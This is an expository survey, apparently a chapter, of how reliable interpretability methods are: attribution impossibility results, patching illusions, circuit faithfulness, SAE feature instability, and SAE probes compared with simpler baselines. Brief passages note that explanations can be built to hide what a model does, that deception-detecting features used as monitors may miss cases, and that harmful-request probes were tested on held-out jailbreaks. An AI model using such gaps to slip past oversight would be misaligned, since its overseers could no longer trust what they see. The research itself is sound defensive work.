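Some attribution methods cannot answer certain questions about a model, however carefully someone computes them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods with two properties that their designers usually present as strengths:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to f(x) − E f(X), the difference between the model's output for the input x and its average output over a set of baseline inputs X.
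- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution is what it would be if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Suppose a user wants to decide between two possible behaviours near x, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income", and sees only the attributions. Let p be the user's chance of being right about a rising model, and q the chance of being right about a falling one, each in the worst case. The theorem states that

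p + q ≤ 1.

Flipping a coin gives p = q = 0.5, so no rule for reading the attributions has a better guarantee than guessing.

The theorem makes two main assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around x, and some baseline inputs lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Second, the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near x with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption. Linear models do not, and attributions are informative for them.

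The idea behind the proof is visible in two models of a loan applicant's income x:

A(x) = x

B(x) = 3x − 2x²

The applicant has x = 1 and the baseline is x = 0. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so every complete method gives income an attribution of 1 in both. If income rises to 1.1, model A's score rises to 1.10, but model B's falls to 0.88. An applicant who learns that income contributed +1 cannot tell whether earning more would help. This remains true if we add the same function of the applicant's debts to both models, because linearity keeps the attribution for income the same.

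The attributions in this example correctly describe how the applicant differs from the baseline, but they don't show what happens if the applicant changes. For very small changes, the plain gradient does show this, and it is 1 for model A and −1 for model B. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs and looking at the results.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether attributions work for typical models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of several real datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance, both at predicting which direction of change would raise the output and at identifying features the output was sensitive to. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but they too were close to chance on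 images. Because very different models can have the same attributions, someone who wants to hide what a model does can build one whose explanations look harmless.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

The same difficulties arise inside the network. Barez and colleagues recount that, between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to compile a rich catalogue of the information present in activations. Whether the models used this information is a separate question, as a tiny network from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, makes clear. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values and combines them into an output y:

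h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

A probe on h₁ can read x perfectly, but h₁ has no effect on the output. Only h₃ passes x on.

Activation patching is a common way to test whether a model uses a particular activation. Researchers copy part of the model's activation from a run on one input into a run on another, and check whether the output changes accordingly. In this network, patching h₃ from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, while patching h₁ leaves it at 1. In this case, patching correctly identifies h₃ as the one the network uses.

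### The patching illusion and the reply to it

The test can mislead when researchers patch a single direction that combines many neurons, as they often do. Suppose they patch the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally. Moving the activation for x = 1 along this direction until it matches the one for x = 5 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, the same as if they had patched h₃. But h₁ never affects the output, and h₂ is always zero in normal operation. The patch used the information in h₁ to make h₂ nonzero, which changed the output through a pathway the network does not normally use.

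Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on unfinished sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed the milk to". The model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". The researchers searched for directions that would reverse this ranking when patched from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order. They measured the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. In the table, a reduction of 100% means that this difference is zero on average, and a higher figure means that the wrong name has the higher average logit.

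| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| A whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that cannot affect the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that cannot affect later MLP or attention components | 127.5% | 63.1% |

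Patching one direction in the MLP layer removed almost half of the model's preference for the correct answer, but patching the whole layer slightly strengthened that preference. Makelov and colleagues consider this direction an illusion because most of its effect vanished when they removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the output. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check.

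*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) showed that the check can reject a correct explanation. Both sides agree that h₃ carries the signal in the tiny network. But the part of the h₃ direction left after the check's correction changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5, so h₃ would count as an illusion too. Wu and colleagues think these effects reflect how networks spread information over many neurons. They also note that the MLP patches reversed at most 4.2% of predictions, which they interpret as failing to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component can matter without reversing predictions, because several components contribute to the same signal.

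The reply shows that the check is not conclusive by itself, but the contrast between patching the whole layer and patching one direction within it remains. Either the layer contains two signals that normally cancel out, or the patch creates a signal that is normally absent. Makelov and colleagues describe these as two views of the same mathematics. Researchers who find a meaningful direction should therefore also patch the whole component and check that the patched activations stay within the range that occurs on real inputs.

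### Circuit faithfulness depends on the deletion method

Sentences about Mary and John are also the standard test for circuits. In 2022, researchers identified a set of attention heads, the units that make up an attention component, that seemed to perform this task in GPT-2 Small. To test a circuit like this, evaluators replace the activity of everything outside it and calculate

faithfulness = 100% × (logit difference with only the circuit intact) / (logit difference in the full model).

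The original researchers reported 87%. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with other reasonable settings. Scores were much higher when they replaced the connections between heads instead of the heads' whole outputs. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with those from another sentence instead of an average over many, or replaced activity at every word instead of only at the positions that the circuit leaves out. The version that best matches the original hypothesis replaces connections at specific positions. Its median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did.

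The score even depends on whether averaging comes before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2.0 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 1.75/2.25, or 78%. Dividing first gives 50% and 300%, which average to 175%. Real scores also varied widely between sentences, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit with a good average score may still behave quite differently from the model on many sentences.

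Some of these choices change what the test measures. Every test sentence calls for a name, so replacing a head's activity with its average preserves the information that a name comes next. Replacing the activity with zeros deletes that information, so the circuit must then include the heads that supply it. A similar choice affected the size of circuits in weight-sparse transformers.

Miller and colleagues demonstrated the consequences on small transformers that researchers had compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit was certain. In one, a connection carried only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. This connection is necessary if deleting it means setting its values to zero, but not if it means substituting values from another input. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had appeared to fail on these models because the answer key was based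 on deletion with zeros and the methods were not. When the answer key used the same kind of deletion as the methods, and all three methods were applied to connections, each found the correct circuit. A faithfulness score is therefore meaningful only together with the deletion method. Evaluators should report the spread of scores across inputs as well as the average.

### Grading interpretability agents

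Language models can now run such experiments themselves, and evaluators have to check their conclusions. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component does. The agent proposed hypotheses, ran patching and other experiments, and revised its explanations, using about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's explanations matched the human researchers'.

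The agent did fairly well by this measure, but no better overall than a single prompt that gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results. The comparison with published work had several faults, including some doubtful human labels. For example, researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word, but on 150 ordinary texts the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that rejected this label would have lost marks for a reasonable conclusion. The grading also ignored how the agent reached its answer, so a lucky guess could score as well as careful experiments.

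Claude had also memorised at least one of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the circuit for the Mary and John task, without any experiments, it listed the heads and their roles. This had not been apparent from its work on the task, where its explanations were imperfect and mostly avoided the published terminology. To test how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed scrambled data into the experimental results. Its performance fell sharply once more than 70% of the data was scrambled, so it did use the evidence. Below that level, performance hardly changed, either because Claude could still interpret the noisy data or because it remembered the answer.

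Haklay and colleagues propose a partial remedy, a test that needs no human labels. If two heads do the same job, giving one head the other's weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They used the size of this change as the distance between heads, and scored each grouping from −1 to 1 by whether heads were closer to their own group than to others. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small, the experts' groups scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. Across five tasks, groupings with higher scores usually agreed better with the experts, although there was almost no relationship for Pythia-160M. The test checks only which heads belong together, so describing their function wrongly would not lower an agent's score.

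## Do repeated explanations agree? Tests of stability

Evaluators can test whether an explanation is stable without knowing the correct one. They can rerun the method with another random seed, change the input in a way that doesn't affect the output, or apply a second method to the same prediction. If a rerun gives a different explanation, the model can't have caused the difference, because it hasn't changed. Disagreement between two methods is harder to interpret, since they may measure different things. Agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is true. An edge detector, for example, outlines the same pixels every time, whatever the model does.

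### Measures of agreement

Suppose two methods rank the features behind a loan refusal as follows.

| Feature | Rank, method A | Rank, method B | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Debts | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Age | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| Savings | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Job | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Top-k overlap is the number of features that appear in both top-k lists, divided by k. The two top-three lists share income and debts, so their overlap is 2/3, or 67%. Two random lists would have an average overlap of k/n, where n is the total number of features. That is 60% in this example, so an overlap of 67% is hardly better than chance.

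Rank correlation uses the whole order:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 8) / (5 × 24) = 0.60

A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. Two random orderings of five items reach 0.60 or more about 18% of the time, so evaluators need many predictions before they can draw conclusions. Neither measure accounts for signs. Two methods could both rank income first and still disagree about whether it helped the applicant.

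### When attribution methods conflict

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared explanations from LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient-based methods. One of the models explained was a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk categories from seven features of a defendant. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation between the two methods' feature rankings was negative for several defendants. Agreement looked better when measured by overlap in the top five features, but any two lists of five out of seven features share at least three.

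The methods disagreed more on a news classifier, where the features are words. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same position in both lists. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP, which scored whole regions, but only 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels.

Some of these conflicts follow from the methods' definitions. Plain gradients usually agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input value, but the two pairs conflicted. As in the earlier loan example, a gradient and an integrated-gradients score can have opposite signs and both be correct, because the gradient describes a small change and the integrated-gradients score describes a difference from a baseline. Users who know which question they need to answer can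 choose the method that fits it.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. In a separate study, 25 participants compared conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network. Their most common reasons for preferring one were the method's theory or publication date (33%) and a better match with their own intuition (32%). A match with intuition makes an explanation plausible but is not evidence that it is faithful. Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb and five had no way to decide. These 12 people make up the paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do. The other two suggested measuring faithfulness or something similar.

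*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This may spare users the difficulty of choosing between conflicting explanations, but methods can agree and still be wrong.

### Sampling noise and shifted inputs

Sampling noise probably played little part in these conflicts, because Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations hardly changed. For LIME on tabular data, this took 3,000 samples. Users who take fewer samples add noise as another source of disagreement.

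LIME makes m altered copies of an input, for instance by hiding some of its words, and fits a linear model to the network's outputs. Each run draws different copies. If every copy hides each feature with a probability of one half and all copies count equally, the standard error of a feature's score is roughly

2s/√m,

where s is the standard deviation of the errors in the linear fit. Take s = 0.1 and two features with true scores of 0.05 and 0.04. A run with 100 copies puts them in the wrong order about 36% of the time, and a run with 3,000 copies about 3% of the time. In practice LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original, which makes the effective sample smaller. The user also chooses how fast this weight falls with distance, and extra samples cannot remove the effect of that choice.

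Explanations can also change while a model's predictions stay the same. For example, suppose a model computes 0.5 × temperature + 2 × wind speed. At 20 °C and a wind speed of 10, multiplying gradient by input gives temperature a score of 10 and wind a score of 20. If a developer switches to kelvins and subtracts a constant to compensate, every prediction stays the same, but temperature's score rises to about 147, making it the more important feature. Integrated gradients change in the same way if the baseline is zero. Moving the baseline from 0 K to 273 K, which is 0 °C, restores the original scores. Plain gradients stay the same throughout. The same problem can occur with images if a developer adds a constant to every pixel and cancels its effect in the network's first layer. An attribution that depends on a baseline is therefore hard to interpret unless its author reports the baseline.

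### Which SAE features recur across seeds?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on identical data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and by decoder weights gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

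By this measure, 42% of features recurred in 32,000-feature SAEs for Pythia-160M, and 30% in 131,000-feature SAEs for Llama 3 8B. Even across nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of one SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched features were easy to describe, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run therefore misses interpretable features that another run would find. Transcoders have a similar problem, since few features recurred in the largest ones that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested.

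Evaluators should check that the runs they compare used different seeds. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the SAEs in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which may make them look more alike than SAEs from independent runs would. In the extreme case, two runs of an SAE with frozen random directions, like the baseline of Korznikov and colleagues, would match perfectly if they shared a seed.

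In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the others and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. The table compares several designs with similar numbers of active features. The hierarchical version of TopK trains one SAE to work at several levels of sparsity.

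| SAE type | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total strength | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable design reconstructs activations least accurately. Longer training made TopK more stable only up to a point, and about 8% of its features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

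Removing unstable features did little harm. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are less active, and the model's loss still rose much less than when they removed the stable ones. But average loss barely reflects rare events, so a feature that responds only to an unusual, dangerous request would also look unimportant on this test.

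Recurrence did pass a test that descriptions of features often fail. When the researchers gave GPT-2 random weights, the share of stable features collapsed.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

The number of features is another arbitrary choice that changes the result. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features one at a time from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Features that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE had missed, while those that made it worse usually duplicated information it already had.

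Of the 1,536 features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for GPT-2, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in an SAE with 768 features. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete.

Larger dictionaries tend to have a different fault, combining simpler features into one. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. An SAE with room for nine can give each combination its own feature, so only one is active. Training rewards this because it is sparser, although "blue square" is no more basic than "blue" and "square".

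To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they do not fully replace the original features. Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task.

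### Splitting, absorption and hedging

When a dictionary grows, a broad feature may split into narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found an SAE with one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Splitting does little harm if users find all the narrower features.

Absorption is harder to notice, because a feature that seems to represent a general concept fails to respond to particular examples of it. It can arise as follows:

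1. A model's activation for the word "short" contains a direction s for "starts with S" and a direction h for the word itself. Suppose that both have length 1 and are at right angles, so a = s + h.
2. A readable SAE would have one feature for s and another for h. For "short", both would be active with a strength of 1, and the sparsity penalty would be 2λ.
3. Training can instead turn the second feature's direction into (s + h)/√2. This feature alone, with a strength of √2, reproduces the activation exactly, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ.
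4. The "starts with S" feature must now stay off for "short", or it would add s twice. It still responds to other words starting with S, so someone who looks only at its strongest examples will miss the exception.

Chanin and colleagues found this case in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The feature for "starts with S" generally worked well but was inactive for "short", while a feature for the word "short" was active. Deleting the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect disappeared if they first removed the "starts with S" direction from that feature.

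The study found absorption in every SAE it tested, and absorption was more common in wider and sparser ones. A feature that appears to detect deception could have similar gaps, so a developer should measure how many known cases it misses before using it as a monitor.

Making the dictionary smaller leads to hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) defines this as an SAE mixing correlated concepts into one feature because it has too few features. Suppose concept 2 occurs in 20% of concept 1's appearances and never without it, and the SAE has a single feature for both. If the two directions f₁ and f₂ have length 1 and are at right angles, the direction with the lowest reconstruction error is proportional to f₁ + 0.24f₂. Its average squared error is 0.15, compared with 0.20 for f₁ alone, but the feature no longer represents only concept 1.

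Hedging became less severe as the researchers widened their SAEs from 128 to 65,536 features, but it did not disappear. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by making small groups of features reconstruct the activation on their own, but these small groups are prone to hedging. Giving the smaller groups less weight in training improved several benchmark scores, though no single weight removes both absorption and hedging for every feature.

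### Attempts to make features more stable

Several groups tried to stabilise SAEs in 2025, for example by tying features to real data points or by training on text the language model had generated. In 2026, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 features that recurred most often. They used these as the starting point for a new SAE, which they trained briefly. The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and did about as well on standard benchmarks.

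The researchers selected features that recurred, which partly explains the high stability of the result. The small loss in reconstruction quality from this selection is more informative. The method requires training several SAEs, and the final training made some of the features less stable again.

Gerasimov and colleagues also suggest that some features do not recur because two SAEs may find the same group of dimensions but divide it differently. Similarly, two people can describe positions in a city with axes that run north and east, or northeast and northwest, and both be right. In a test with artificial data, 80 features pointed in unrelated directions, while 20 shared a two-dimensional plane. The unrelated features recurred almost every time, but those in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time.

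On GPT-2, one run's unstable features covered nearly the same space as another's. Researchers might therefore get more stable results by interpreting such spaces as a whole. But these spaces were large, with an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions, so knowing that a concept lies somewhere inside one doesn't narrow down its location much.

### Many circuits for the same behaviour

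Circuits may not be unique either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit as a set of logic gates.

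They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for each in the network. Both algorithms fitted, with 159 ways in total to match their steps to neurons so that every intervention on a step had the predicted effect.

Some of the circuits in these counts may differ by only one connection. XOR also has only four input combinations, so many circuits can pass. A more complex task might rule out more of them. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but larger networks had more. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They have not shown that language models have as many, but nobody has shown that the problem disappears in models that large.

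### Which uses survive disagreement?

One reply to disagreement between explanations is that a model can have many valid descriptions. Physicists, for example, can describe the same motion with forces or with energies and get the same predictions. Paulo and Belrose treat SAE features as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a list of the model's true parts. Méloux and colleagues also think it is reasonable to judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict or control the model.

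This reply works when users can test the result directly. A developer who uses a feature to detect spam needs it to work on new messages, even if another seed would have produced a different feature. A developer who steers a model can likewise measure the intended effect and the side effects. An unstable explanation can also suggest a fault, such as a model's reliance on a hospital tag, which an auditor can confirm by adding the tag to other images.

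Disagreement between explanations is a problem for claims that depend on an explanation being complete or unique. If an SAE has no feature for deception, one trained with another seed or a larger dictionary might still have one. Disabling one circuit for a dangerous ability may leave another circuit that supports it. If one method attributes a loan refusal mainly to income and another to debts, a lender who must give the applicant the main reason cannot choose freely between them, because the applicant may act on the answer.

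## Do interpretability methods beat simpler tools?

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to compare SAEs with simpler tools on tasks they could describe without mentioning interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests. They reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with harder problems, such as recognising a model that fakes good behaviour, SAEs should already make something new possible.

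### Setting up a fair contest

1. Choose a task that matters to someone and has a measurable result.
2. Find the strongest cheap alternative. To classify activations, this may be logistic regression. To change a model's behaviour, it may be a well-written prompt, and to investigate a model, an ordinary conversation with it.
3. Give both sides the same training data and tuning effort, and choose the settings on separate validation data.
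4. Test on examples from a different source than the training data.

Breaking the third rule can make a useless method look helpful. Suppose two probes both have a true AUC of 0.90, and each test-set measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. An evaluator who reports the higher of the two test scores for each dataset will get an average of about 0.911. The second probe seems to have raised the AUC by about 0.011, although it is no better than the first.

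### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran such a comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. They used activations from Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. To build an SAE probe, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They hypothesized that using a few meaningful features would make a probe less likely to learn accidental patterns, and that this would help most when data is scarce or poor.

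The alternatives worked directly on the activations. They were logistic regression, regression on the activations' main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a small neural network, each with ten settings to choose from.

For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the alternative to SAE probes with the highest validation AUC and recorded its test AUC. They then added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the selection. Any improvement in test AUC is what a developer would gain from having SAE probes available. This is a better test than comparing averages, because a method that does worse on most datasets can still be useful if developers can tell in advance where it will do better.

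| Condition | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing: balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples | Selection chose SAE probes for 14 of 113 datasets, and average AUC fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
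| Distribution shift | Eight datasets with translated or otherwise altered test text | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data do not resemble the test data, so selecting by validation score makes no sense. Kantamneni and colleagues instead compared one SAE probe with logistic regression. When data were scarce or unbalanced, SAE probes were selected for up to 40 datasets, which gave them many chances to improve results. Validation scores from a few examples are noisy, so selection might have missed a small real advantage, but a developer would face the same difficulty.

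In one failure under distribution shift, a feature that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after they were translated into French. The AUC fell because the feature was inactive on the French words.

The results also depended on which alternatives the SAE probes were compared with. The SAE probes described so far read only the last token, and they beat the alternatives on 2.2% of datasets. On a sample of 60 datasets, taking each feature's highest value over the whole text raised their win rate to 19.6%. The rate fell to 8.7% when the researchers also let the ordinary probes combine information from all tokens.

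SAEs did better at exposing faults in datasets. In a standard collection of sentences labelled for grammar, one feature seemed to detect ungrammatical text but did not match many of the labels. A majority vote of three language models suggested that about a quarter of the labels were wrong, and on those examples the feature was more accurate than logistic regression. But logistic regression had also flagged many of the mislabelled sentences. In a post about the paper, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels write that existing SAE software made such faults considerably easier to find, and that their simpler method might miss a fault that was only the second or third strongest pattern.

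Better reconstruction did not reliably produce better probes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Over that period, designs got better at reconstructing activations with a given number of features, but probing scores rose only slightly, and the trend was not statistically significant. According to the post, newer designs also did not consistently do better on most of the practical tasks in SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs. A developer who chooses an SAE by its reconstruction score may therefore get no better results on their task.

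### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise prompts with harmful intent. The 4,046 training examples included four jailbreaks, which are texts designed to trick a model into complying with harmful requests. The 3,850 prompts in the final test came from other sources and included two new jailbreaks. Some of the test prompts were harmless requests about harmful text, such as an instruction to repeat it in capital letters, so a probe could not succeed by spotting alarming words.

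A linear probe on the activations had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. Probes that used a single SAE feature did worse even on the training data. With about 20 features, SAE probes classified familiar prompts almost perfectly but did clearly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap.

The team trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations to see whether the SAEs had discarded relevant information. Compared with probes trained on the original activations, AUC was only 0.002 lower on familiar test data but 0.048 lower on the new data. With the larger drop, a probe that had ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 0.1% of pairs would do so in about 5%.

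The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to clean the data. They had noticed that an SAE feature for question marks separated the classes, since only the harmless prompts contained questions. Without this cleaning, the linear probe might have learned the same shortcut and generalised less well.

This result was only one of the team's reasons for giving research on improving SAEs lower priority. Other groups had found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at steering and at removing knowledge from models. Problems such as absorption made the team doubt that SAEs were close to finding a model's true concepts. The few successes mostly involved unusual tasks or simple concepts, and the team thought that a major advance should not need such a long search for good uses. They still recommended SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour.

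Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that even a perfect SAE might not make sparse probes generalise better. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers do better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the features and exclude the irrelevant ones. Smith and colleagues also became less sure that an ideal SAE should do better, but argued that the size of the gap was still evidence against current SAEs.

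### AxBench: detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering on two Gemma 2 models. The 500 concepts came from the published labels of SAE features. Supervised methods received 144 training examples per concept, half of them written by GPT-4o mini to include the concept. The detection test also contained misleading examples, which used a related word in a different sense.

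For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths per concept, chose the one that scored best on five instructions and reported its score on five others.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
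| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Most of the SAEs' shortfall in detection came from their labels. When the researchers chose the feature using training examples instead of labels, AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counted words did about as well, which means much of this test required no access to the model's activations. Using training examples to choose the feature did not improve steering. The gap between detection and steering was even wider for the linear probe, which was among the best methods at detection and among the worst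 at steering.

Later work found better ways to choose features for steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) filters them by their effect on the model's output. On AxBench, the filtered features beat every other method that steers activations at layer 31, and reached 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20. But the best such method in the original study scored only 0.40 at layer 31, compared with 1.07 for prompting. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports further gains from ranking features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that taking the features most correlated with a behaviour is not the best choice.

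Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled features by matching them to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. On several of these sites' topics, SAE steering scored below prompting but about as well as low-rank fine-tuning had in AxBench. However, the fine-tuning score came from the original 500 concepts, while the SAE scores came from the new tags. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the original concepts, which suggests that the tags were easier. Better evidence for the new labels is that SAE steering nearly matched prompting on the rating for including the concept.

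Jørgensen and Hansen also write that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept. They add that comparing other methods with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train models to follow instructions. For a developer who only wants to change a model's behaviour, that training is a good reason to use a prompt.

### Can SAEs discover what nobody thought to look for?

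Probing and AxBench both test concepts that someone has already named. A probe needs labelled examples, and nobody can collect examples of a fault they do not suspect. An SAE needs no labels, so defenders of SAEs argue that they are best used to suggest hypotheses, which researchers can then check by other means.

Marks puts more weight on a different use, in which developers know about an unwanted cue but have no data that isolates it. Without using gender labels, he and his colleagues removed a classifier's reliance on gender by disabling SAE features that a person judged to be about gender. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks became less confident that the method would succeed on harder problems, but he still thinks few other techniques could address them. Another researcher in the discussion doubted that developers would often be in this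 situation, since they could put the same effort into creating the missing data.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested discovery directly by looking for unknown differences between two models. Both models answered the same 1,000 user prompts. In one method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and software grouped and summarised them. In the other, a separate model with an SAE processed the answers, and the researchers looked for features that were active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. They then checked the hypotheses from both methods on 500 new prompts.

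The two methods were about equally accurate. In a comparison of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods detected that the newer version used more tables, and a count confirmed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. This change appeared as more pipe and hyphen characters in the SAE method's results, and as more organised information in the plain method's. Only the SAE method's results explicitly included an increase in mathematical notation. In another pair of models, only the plain method detected that fine-tuning had cut the average answer from 496 tokens to 68.

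Neither method revealed that one model had been trained to assume its user was female, because the assumption rarely affected its answers to these prompts. The study applied the SAE only to the answers, so it does not rule out discoveries from a model's own activations.

### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

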